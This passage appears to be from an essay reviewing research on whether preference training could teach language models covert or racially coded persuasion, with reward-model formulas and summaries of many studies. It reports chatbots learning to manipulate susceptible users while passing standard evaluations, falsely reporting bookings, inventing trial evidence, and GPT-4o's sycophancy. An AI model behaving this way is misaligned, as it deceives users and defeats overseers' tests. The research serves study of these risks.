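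The closest real example involves words with no political meaning. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model continue medical abstracts. The base version used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the version trained on human preferences used it 51.4 times. They then asked people in the Global South, where technology companies often recruit raters, to choose between abstracts with many or few of the words that the trained version favoured. Participants preferred the abstracts with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

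Such a slight preference might therefore be enough to change a model's vocabulary considerably. But the two versions of Llama also differed in other parts of their training, and the participants were not Llama's actual raters. The 85-fold increase is also imprecise, because the base version's rate of 0.6 per million comes from only one or two uses in 2.3 million words.

When one abstract in a pair contained "nuanced", the preference for the version with more favoured words fell to 46.6%. Juzek and Ward suggest the word may have stood out to readers. If so, people stopped rewarding a cue once they noticed it, as in the worked example. However, Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

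Raters' objections may also affect which codes survive training. Shapira and colleagues show that a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose coded answers beat plain ones 60% of the time in nine types of comparison out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the code is blatant. Coded answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly lower than that of plain ones, because reward models usually score answers in log-odds, where 60% is +0.4 and 1% is −4.6.

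Very weak training on these scores would make coded answers slightly rarer. Stronger training would make them more common, because it would favour the nine subtle types and drop the blatant one. Raters who catch only blatant codes could therefore leave the model with subtler ones.

### How training amplifies a small advantage

Developers usually don't train a system on reward alone, because it might then produce strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

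objective = average reward − β × drift

Drift is measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability) over the trained system's answers. β is the weight on the penalty, so when β is small, the system can change a great deal for a small gain in reward.

At the best trade-off, reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ original probability) must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, making one answer slightly more likely and another slightly less likely would improve the objective. Rearranging this gives:

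new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) attributes this standard result to earlier work, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof.

To apply this to the worked example, suppose the reward is the approval rate and the original model uses the coded phrasing in one answer out of 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. With a gap of 0.052 and β = 0.01, training multiplies these odds by exp(5.2), or about 181, and the phrasing appears in about 15% of answers. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds by only 2.8.

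| Raters in the example | Reward gap | Share of coded answers at β = 0.05 | Share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hold the attitude, 10% notice | +0.052 | 0.3% | 15% |
| A third hold the attitude, 10% notice | +0.004 | 0.11% | 0.15% |
| All hold the attitude, 40% notice | −0.032 | 0.05% | 0.004% |

A weak penalty can thus make a rare phrasing common, but only if the reward gap is big enough. The phrasing stays rare at both values of β if only a third of raters hold the attitude, and training almost eliminates it if raters notice often enough.

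The effect of these values of β depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward model works in log-odds, an approval rate of 55.2% gives the code an advantage of about 0.21 instead of 0.052. The coded share at β = 0.05 would then be about 6% instead of 0.3%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists weak penalties among common settings.

The formula describes perfect training, which real training only approximates. A model can't adjust the probability of each phrase separately, and developers may stop training long before the optimum. Research on sycophancy still gives some support to the predicted direction of change. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For roughly 30–40% of these questions, answers that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher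 on average than answers that corrected it. When the researchers generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others.

### When raters are mistaken about what they read

Raters in the worked example reward an answer that they would reject if they recognised the code. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe this kind of error mathematically. They assume that people value an output according to its features, such as whether it is simple or valid, and that each feature has a fixed weight:

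true value = sum of (weight of each feature × how strongly the output has it)

feedback = sum of (weight of each feature × how strongly the rater believes the output has it)

In one of their examples, a person evaluates four pieces of code on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it and believes that none of the four has one. The weight the evaluator places on vulnerabilities is therefore multiplied by zero every time. The feedback would be the same whether the evaluator hated vulnerabilities or loved them, so a system that learns from it could end up with a reward for writing them. Showing the evaluator more of the code would not help, because the evaluator has already seen all of it.

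Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator does spot. The evaluator's reaction to this piece reveals the missing weight, even though the evaluator still misses the other vulnerability. More generally, if people sometimes notice a harmful feature, that may be enough to learn that they dislike it.

The method works only if developers know what each rater believed about each answer. Raters in the worked example notice the code 10% of the time. If developers knew which raters had noticed it, they could treat the 30% figure as those raters' informed opinion and penalise the code everywhere. An ordinary reward model is trained without this information, with every rating treated as a response to the text as written, so it learns the average of 55.2%.

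A covert cue may also be harder to deal with than a missed vulnerability. In Lang and Forré's model, a vulnerability that nobody sees adds nothing to the feedback, but an unnoticed code adds eight points in the worked example. Khoo's theory can explain this within their model, because on that theory the reader comes to believe that the programme mainly benefits poor African Americans. Developers could in principle take that belief into account.

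Saul's theory poses a harder problem because she thinks a covert cue makes an existing attitude more active without adding a particular belief. If so, the weights a rater applies change as the rater reads, and knowing the rater's beliefs about the answer would not be enough to correct the rating. The equations of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are a better starting point here because they let a rater's preferences depend on the rater's state. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have working conditions in mind, so a model of covert cues would also have to let the answer change that state.

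### Persuasion without a visible author

Lodoen and Orchard study RLHF as a form of rhetoric. They borrow the term "procedural rhetoric" from the video game and media scholar Ian Bogost, who uses it for persuasion that works through rules and processes instead of words or images. They argue that raters' choices help determine which phrasings sound natural, and that users then see these phrasings as a neutral, almost authorless standard, without knowing who the raters were or what views they held.

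This matters for coded appeals because knowing the speaker helps people recognise them. A chatbot's answer about crime gives readers much less information about the speaker than a candidate's advertisement does. Lodoen and Orchard do not test whether this makes readers less suspicious, and their paper is mostly about language norms, the search for information and personal relationships. But they cite a finding by Gallegos and colleagues that labelling text as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, so the lack of a human author may not make readers more wary.

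They also describe a loop in which people train language models and then learn from them. This loop could extend the selection argument beyond a single model. If people publish text that one model wrote and developers train the next model on it, a favoured phrasing will be more common at the start of the next round.

### How far the objections go

A mixed pool of raters provides real protection, as the drop from 55.2% to 50.4% shows. It protects best when some raters react against the code, because raters who don't react dilute the preference without cancelling it. But the way developers choose raters can make the pool less mixed. Lodoen and Orchard report that OpenAI selected people who often agreed with one another, at a rate of 76%. When few raters recognise a code, this kind of selection could exclude those who do, because they will disagree with the rest.

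Written guidelines can also help, because a rater who has to check an answer for accuracy has less room to follow a gut feeling. But a rule against racist content works only when the rater recognises the content as racist, so it may penalise open appeals and miss coded ones.

Some training does not depend on human approval because a program can check the answers. For example, a model that writes code is rewarded when the code passes tests, and a coded phrase such as "inner city" does not increase that reward. But no program can check whether an argument about welfare is good, so developers are likely to rely on human approval for the answers where coded appeals matter most.

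Developers could train on an AI judge's approval instead of people's. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this approach, since a judge that follows explicit rules may not inherit raters' biases. Developers can also give an AI judge the same argument thousands of times, with and without a suspect phrase, to test whether the phrase changes its judgment. But AI judges learn from human writing and often from human ratings. Sap and colleagues studied PerspectiveAPI, a popular program for detecting toxic language, and found that its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people high in racist beliefs than to those of other people. A single AI judge also applies any bias it has to every comparison, so it lacks the protection of a mixed pool of raters.

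The best reason to doubt a large effect is that contested policy makes up a small share of training. Suppose a developer collects a million comparisons, 1% of them concern such policies, and in one out of 50 of those only one of the answers is coded. That leaves 200 useful comparisons, too few to reliably detect even the 5.2-point advantage. The reward model might still learn the preference indirectly. If raters like vivid descriptions of danger on many subjects, coded arguments about crime could score well for the same reason.

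Once the reward model has learned such a preference, the rarity of the subject offers less protection, because the formula applies to each question separately. It also helps little that raters care more about clarity than about coded language, since an answer can be both clear and coded.

### Class, nationality and profession

The selection argument applies to any attitude that raters share, not only racial ones, if a phrase can activate the attitude without stating it and doing so raises their approval. An argument about trade might refer to "foreign-owned" firms when ownership is irrelevant, or an argument about tax might mention people who "work for a living". Not every such phrase will have an effect. In White's experiment, the phrase "working American" families did little to connect racial attitudes with support for food stamps.

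Social norms may be weaker in these cases. Many people see nothing wrong with openly favouring their own country or class, so they might not object to the cue if they noticed it. Suppose raters approve of a plain answer 50% of the time, and of an answer with such a cue 58% of the time when they don't notice the cue and 50% when they do. The cue then raises average approval unless every rater notices it. But an open appeal might work just as well, in which case training would not particularly favour hidden ones, and the problem would be ordinary bias, which is easier to find.

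Professional identity is a greater concern because developers often want experts to rate specialist answers. An answer about who should be allowed to prescribe a drug might mention "proper medical training" in a way that appeals to doctors' pride without strengthening the argument. If all the raters are doctors, most may share the attitude, and the pool will be more like the one that approves of the coded answer 55.2% of the time than the one that approves 50.4% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is stronger when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, because the rater may share the belief behind the question. Experts who rate answers to their own test questions would be in that position.

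## What experiments on trained models have found

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model learns racially coded persuasion from people's approval. A direct test would measure raters' racial attitudes, train a model on their choices between political arguments, and compare how often it used coded phrases before and after training. Researchers have instead tested whether models learn to flatter, lie or stir up hostility when rewarded for it. Their results are mainly evidence about the last step of the selection argument, in which training makes a rewarded behavior more common. They provide much less evidence about whether hinting at race wins approval.

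### Learning whom to manipulate

Companies that run chatbots can train them on their users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used language models to play its users. In each round they collected conversations, picked out those with the best and worst ratings, and trained the chatbot to talk more like the best and less like the worst. They did this in four settings:

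- **Therapy.** A user describes a temptation, such as going back to heroin, and likes replies that support it.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a reservation, but the booking tool fails, and only the chatbot sees the error message.
- **Advice.** An undecided user asks about doing something harmful, such as skipping a transplant medicine. Users who go ahead report a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards.
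- **Politics.** A user's question reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

Apart from some of its advice, the original chatbot behaved well almost all the time. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, falsely reporting successful bookings and leaving out the dangers of harmful choices. It praised Stalin when a user asked whether violence was sometimes necessary for social change.

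In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users susceptible, and gave the chatbot a short memory of each user's past conversations. It learned to manipulate the 2% and treat everyone else properly. For example, a chef called Mateo wrote that he had been shouting at his staff and his wife. If the memory described Mateo as independent, the chatbot offered to help him find the causes of his anger. If it described him as gullible, the chatbot told him that his staff were weak and his wife should be more submissive.

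In further tests where half of the users were susceptible, the chatbot could also identify the susceptible users from less obvious clues: arbitrary traits, small differences in their first message, or their reply to its first answer. It was sometimes a little less accurate with these clues.

This is a problem for one of the better defences against coded persuasion, a mixed pool of raters. In the worked example of the selection argument, a coded phrase stayed rare when only a third of raters held the relevant attitude. But if a chatbot can tell which users are receptive, then with the weaker of the two penalties in that example, the phrase would appear in about 15% of its answers to them and almost never in its answers to anyone else. A long chat history could easily contain enough about someone's politics for the chatbot to tell whether they are receptive.

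Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. The danger is therefore greater when models are trained on users' ratings than in ordinary RLHF.

Standard evaluations would not have caught the targeted manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on the chatbot that had learned to exploit 2% of users. Its sycophancy scores fell from 0.14 and 0.31 before training to 0.13 and 0.30 afterwards, and its toxicity score fell from 0.12 to 0.10, where lower scores are better. The test questions did not contain the clues that set off the bad behaviour.

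Two remedies had mixed results. The first added ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but they improved the test scores, to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04 in the version the researchers tested. The second used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about reservations and began to talk people out of making them. It told one user who was unsure about subtitles that reading them all weekend could be tiring and that a film trailer might be a better start. A filter that removed openly racist arguments could have a similar effect if it left hints as the highest-rated arguments in the data.

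The experiment's weakness is that the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. The results therefore show how readily training adapts a model to such a preference, but not how many real people have it. Williams and colleagues think it plausible that at least a small minority do.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. According to OpenAI's public account, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy,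 and the company went ahead with the update.

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the incident can't show how much the ratings alone contributed. But it shows that a large developer can ship a model with a fault that its tests weren't designed to find. Users spotted this fault quickly because gushing praise is conspicuous. They would have been far less likely to notice an update that made "inner city" slightly more common in answers about crime.

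### Convincing people of wrong answers

Even if a model can't identify individual raters, it might learn what fools raters in general. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported evidence of this from people rather than simulated users. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct. In one task the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a computer program. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks.

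That result would be the closest to direct support for Irving and Askell's worry about persuasive but misleading answers, but the evidence for it is now in doubt. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a review of the paper's code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had set out to build on the work, and Carroll had co-led the study of user feedback described above, so they were not hostile to the paper's thesis. They became suspicious when their trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

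The cause seemed to be that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the model could have handled up to 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened training stories, and it rated 88.6% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

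Chandna and colleagues then reran one version of the story task with the full text. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. In this corrected experiment, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had gone from about 52% to about 50% in the original.

When the researchers put the missing-text problems back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This doesn't quite fit their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the older model or the original instructions must have contributed to the decline.

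In their review, Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they corrected only one of the experiments. The code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to check. But Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the result in that task.

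Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward model were deliberate. They said they had left the story out to imitate weak supervision, because real evaluators don't have time to read a long article for every answer. They pointed out that popular training software also shortens texts, and that they had never instructed a model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deceiving. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but conceded that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. A reader who commented on the review was unconvinced, because the paper had presented its methods as "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted them with rewards that other researchers had designed to be hacked.

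The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary RLHF, since no sensible developer would train a model to answer questions about stories that it can't read. For political arguments, though, the flawed version of the experiment may be more relevant. There is no full text that could be used to check whether a country should spend less on welfare, so a reward model's scores have to depend largely on how convincing an argument sounds. The corrected experiment suggests that models learn to give correct answers when training rewards correctness, but that incentive is mostly absent for contested policy questions.

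### Winning votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress and had them write campaign statements. Twenty voters, simulated by GPT-4o-mini with different personal histories, each read two statements about the same candidate and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the statements that most voters preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the voters' stated reasons.

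The trained models beat their original versions in 52% to 55% of comparisons. They also wrote more statements that GPT-4o classed as populist or as disinformation. With the first method, for example, the share of Qwen's statements classed as populist rose from 26.7% to 30.0%. One statement described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training, and as standing up to "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterward.

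The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but these results come from different models and methods. The gain comes from Llama with the second method, while both increases come from Qwen with the first method, where Qwen gained only 2.4 points.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the relative change in each kind of statement after training.

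| Model and method | Populism, voters with life histories | Populism, voters with demographic profiles | Disinformation, voters with life histories | Disinformation, voters with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred statements | +12.5% | +24.5% | +22.3% | −12.0% |
| Qwen, statements and reasons | +11.9% | +21.7% | +26.8% | +7.9% |
| Llama, preferred statements | +6.2% | +14.3% | +26.2% | +2.0% |
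| Llama, statements and reasons | +8.5% | +16.8% | +26.2% | +2.0% |

Populism rose with both kinds of voter, but on average disinformation rose only with the first kind. What a model learns from approval evidently depends on who approves, as the selection argument assumes. Competition did not always increase disinformation, though. In a separate task on social media posts, Llama produced less of it after training with the first kind of audience.

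The rise in populism is the result in these experiments that comes closest to coded persuasion, because populist language also wins support by setting one group against another. But the example about the "radical progressive left" names its target. Training moved the model from hinting vaguely at an enemy to attacking one openly, the reverse of what the racial conjecture predicts. This makes sense if simulated voters, like many real ones, see nothing wrong with attacking political opponents. El and Zou did not check for racial hints, so it is unknown whether those also became more common.

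El and Zou tested the trained model on real people only for sales pitches, where people favoured it in 56.2% of 925 choices. That is encouraging for the use of simulated customers but weak support for simulated voters. GPT-4o-mini has had safety training and may react to a racial hint quite differently from a resentful voter. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the job because it involved elections. Such a block would not stop anyone from using a downloadable model.

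### Training for persuasion

A model that wins votes or thumbs-ups has pleased its audience but may not have changed anyone's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured changes of mind directly, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants gave their opinion on one of 707 political issues before and after discussing it with an AI system that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

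The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. Training them on 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations had no clear effect. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. The system then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 percentage points to the average shift for open models, and raised the smallest model's shift from about 6 points to about 9. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

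Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Nobody had asked the models for falsehoods, but the reward model scored replies by their predicted effect on opinion, and accuracy was not part of the score.

However, the study also contains the best evidence that coded appeals would be a minor tool for a persuasive model. Of the eight instructions Hackenburg and colleagues compared, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some psychological techniques did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values. Each extra factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and the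 reward model favoured replies with more claims. If factual claims change people's minds, training for persuasion should mostly teach models to make more of them.

Factual claims could still contain coded appeals, since the choice of facts about crime or welfare can carry a racial association as well as any phrase can. Hackenburg and colleagues did not look for this, and their main measure, the average shift in opinion, can miss racial priming.

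*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A small model acted as prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model, using a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor's reward came almost entirely from increasing the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

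After training, the smaller of the two prosecutor models raised the belief of initially doubtful jurors by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49. But it also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one, and put more pressure on jurors, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". It became worse at recognising invented evidence, even when asked outside the trial, so at least some of the inventions were probably not lies in the usual sense. This fits Irving and Askell's point that a system can mislead people without having a separate idea of the truth to hide.

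Wei and colleagues also tested remedies:

- Explaining which strategies were unacceptable, or first training the model on clean examples, reduced the problem at the start. The improvement faded as training for persuasion continued.
- Training the model to recognise inventions made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it used about as many unacceptable strategies as before.
- Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unacceptable strategy cut their number by more than half. The prosecutor then gained much less in persuasiveness.

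The second result suggests that teaching a model to recognise coded appeals would not stop it from making them. The third is more hopeful, but the penalty depends on the judge being told what to look for. Wei and colleagues gave their judge a list of 11 unacceptable strategies, which includes threats, rumours and false promises but not coded appeals to group prejudice. A prosecutor who learned to mention a defendant's Irish neighbourhood would not be penalised if the neighbourhood was in the evidence.

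The other study gives a reason to doubt that preference training always makes models more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues, such as whether to enlarge the Supreme Court. Some of the texts came from a model trained first on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. The second stage made the model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. A third stage trained it to prefer arguments that had changed more minds over arguments for the same claim that had changed fewer. This added only 0.03 standard deviations, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

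Copying good examples helped here and learning from a comparison did not, which is the reverse of what Hackenburg and colleagues found. The methods were too different for either result to refute the other. Dalmiere and colleagues used a very low learning rate in the third stage, so that stage may have barely changed the model. Their study also found no difference between GPT-4's arguments and a neutral text, which is odd given how persuasive similar models have been elsewhere. Still, a preference in the training data does not guarantee that the trained model will affect people differently.

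### Covert prejudice after feedback training

All of these experiments treat the model as a speaker, but it can also be a listener, with associations that a cue might activate. Researchers have tested this directly for race, using a method based on the matched-guise test, which psychologists developed in 1960. Participants in that test hear the same passage in two accents and describe each speaker. Because the words are the same, any difference in the descriptions reflects the participants' attitudes to people who speak that way.

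In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the test for language models. They used texts in African American English and in Standard American English, with neither mentioning race. The model reads a sentence such as 'He says "..." He is', with one of the texts in the gap, and the researchers record how probable it considers various adjectives as the next word. In one version of the test, the two texts in a pair mean the same thing. The score for an adjective is then:

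score = average of ln(probability after African American English ÷ probability after Standard American English)

Suppose a model gives "brilliant" a probability of 2% after the first text and 4% after the second. The score for that pair is ln(0.5), or about −0.69, so the model associates brilliance more with the Standard English speaker. To measure overt prejudice, researchers replace the texts with words such as "Black" and "white".

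Hofmann and colleagues found that training language models on human feedback reduced overt stereotypes but not covert prejudice against speakers of African American English. The trained models behave somewhat like the voters in Mendelberg's theory, who reject a complaint about "black criminals" but respond to the same idea when nobody mentions race. The cause may be different, however. Raters see and mark down openly racist answers, but they seldom compare answers in a way that would reveal what a model associates with a dialect.

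Hofmann and colleagues tested models that companies had already finished, which differ in many ways besides feedback training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore trained the basic version of Llama 3 8B themselves, using three methods of learning from preferences, and measured its associations before and after. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of covert associations much, though overt associations changed more. The results were similar when they trained for longer, used other sets of preferences or started from another company's model.

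Barnhart and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to translate about 75,000 examples of the preference data into African American English, in case the model they were training had seen too little of the dialect. Training on the translations moved the model's associations slightly towards African American English, but the overall pattern remained. Teaching the model to follow instructions before the preference training made its associations harder to shift.

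Before and after training, Llama 3 linked African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and Standard English with neutral ones, so "covert prejudice" is too simple a description of its associations. The results for jobs looked more like ordinary prejudice. When the texts in the two dialects differed in meaning, nearly all the models associated African American English with less prestigious jobs, though the differences in content could explain part of this result. Training had not removed overt prejudice either, since every model still associated unfavourable traits with Black people when the prompt named them.

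These findings matter more for AI systems that act as raters than for those that try to persuade. A model that has learned to give proper answers when someone mentions race may still react to a cue that suggests race without naming it, and ordinary feedback training apparently does little to change that. The findings do not show that models use coded language to persuade anyone.

### Whether raters' attitudes leak through neutral topics

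The selection argument assumes that raters read political arguments and reward the coded ones. A more worrying possibility is that raters' attitudes reach the model even when the conversations they rate aren't political. For instance, raters from one country might prefer a certain tone or layout, and a model that learned that style might also pick up the opinions that usually go with it.

A small experiment tested this with ratings from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. The researchers used only everyday conversations, leaving out those in which raters had been asked to discuss values or controversies. They trained a separate copy of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on about 600 comparisons from each country. They then asked each copy questions from international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of people in all four countries.

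If attitudes had transferred to the copies, each copy should have agreed most with its own country. The table gives the difference between a copy's similarity to its own country and its average similarity to the other three, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Country of the raters | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Chile | −0.033 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |

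None of these differences was statistically significant. All four copies agreed most with American and British opinion, probably because of the original model's training data. The ratings did slightly affect style. The American copy used more colons and the British copy used more questions, but a program built to tell their writing apart was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

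The result is reassuring but weak, because the experiment used only six hundred comparisons. A developer with millions might find an effect that could not be detected with so few. National averages are also a crude measure, because people within a country disagree about most of the questions in such surveys.

One model can pass a preference to another through training data that seems unrelated to the preference. Researchers call this subliminal learning, though it has no connection with words flashed on a screen. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that process images as well as text. A "teacher" model with a preference for an animal, such as pandas, produced numbers for an unrelated visual task, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to share the preference. For pandas, the effect grew as the student saw more examples. The strength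 of the effect varied a great deal with the animal, the model and the way the teacher generated the numbers.

Human raters are unlikely to pass on their attitudes in the same way. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who first described subliminal learning in 2025, found that it generally required a teacher and student built from the same original model, so that tiny quirks in the teacher's output could influence the student. A person and a language model share no such origin, but an AI judge and the model it rates might, particularly if a developer uses one version of a model to rate the answers of another. Removing every political conversation from the training data would then be a less reliable safeguard than it is with human raters.

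## Whether human raters notice that they are being primed

In the worked example of the selection argument, coded answers lost their advantage once raters noticed the code more than about 29% of the time. But noticing can mean several things. Suppose a rater reads an argument for cutting a welfare programme that mentions "inner city" families. The rater may notice the cue itself, an odd phrase that the argument doesn't need. They may notice its meaning, that many Americans associate the phrase with Black people. Or they may notice its effect, that it made them like the argument more.

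The effect of a cue is harder to notice than the cue itself or its meaning. A rater can find the cue by reading carefully, and someone who knows the code can explain what it means. But the effect is the difference between the choice the rater made and the one they would have made after reading other words, and they never see that other choice.

There may also be very little to see. In the worked example, raters who missed the code approved of the coded answer 58% of the time instead of 50%. Suppose the phrase brings resentment to mind in 16% of readings and always wins approval when it does:

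0.16 × 100% + 0.84 × 50% = 58%

Half of those 16% would have approved anyway, so the phrase changes only 8 judgements in 100. A rater who says the phrase made no difference is right 92% of the time, but the reward model still learns the whole 8-point bias.

Priming distorts training data if it changes ratings, whether or not raters notice it. A rater who knows what "inner city" suggests, but still likes the argument a little better because of it, submits the same rating as one who noticed nothing. Saul and Mendelberg would expect few such raters, because they think a covert cue stops working once people recognise it. No published experiment seems to have tested this on people who rate AI answers, but several have tested whether people notice a political slant in an AI system and whether noticing protects them from its influence.

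### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others used an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Both the favourable and the critical assistant shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations.

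Few participants in the study by Jakesch and colleagues noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those it agreed with thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those it disagreed with. When asked whether the assistant had influenced their argument, 34% of those it agreed with said yes, compared with about 20% of those it disagreed with. The group that noticed the slant more often was therefore less likely to report being influenced, and may have been right, since it accepted fewer suggestions.

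These figures don't prove that most participants were wrong to deny being influenced. The share who called social media good rose by 10 percentage points, which could happen if one person in ten changed their answer and the rest were right that they hadn't been influenced. The answers about balance are better evidence of unawareness, because independent judges found that 86% of the assistant's full sentences supported its assigned side.

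Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and others published two further experiments in 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). On a five-point scale, those who wrote with a slanted AI assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions considered them "reasonable and balanced" (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

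Another group in the first experiment read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect. Raters are more like this group because they read finished text rather than write it with the system. The experiments with writing assistants therefore probably overstate how much a slanted answer would sway a rater.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people, on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty, weeks before the writing task. Its results are therefore more convincing than those from 2023, when participants had to recall their earlier opinions after the task. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how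 you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped".

A general warning may fail because someone who knows that an assistant is biased still doesn't know which of their thoughts came from it, or how much to discount them. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better next to the biased suggestion. She also offers three possible explanations for the shift in attitudes. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, they may infer their attitudes from it, or the assistant's points may come to mind more easily. Only the last would apply to raters, who write nothing, and it is also the closest to priming.

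### Spotting the bias and moving anyway

People in conversation with a chatbot seem to notice bias more often. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services, asked the chatbot for feedback and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave education 5.0 more and cut public safety by 6.6.

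Of the participants who talked to a biased version, 54% recognised the bias. But Fisher and colleagues found no significant sign that recognising it protected them, and these participants were swayed about as much as those who did not notice.

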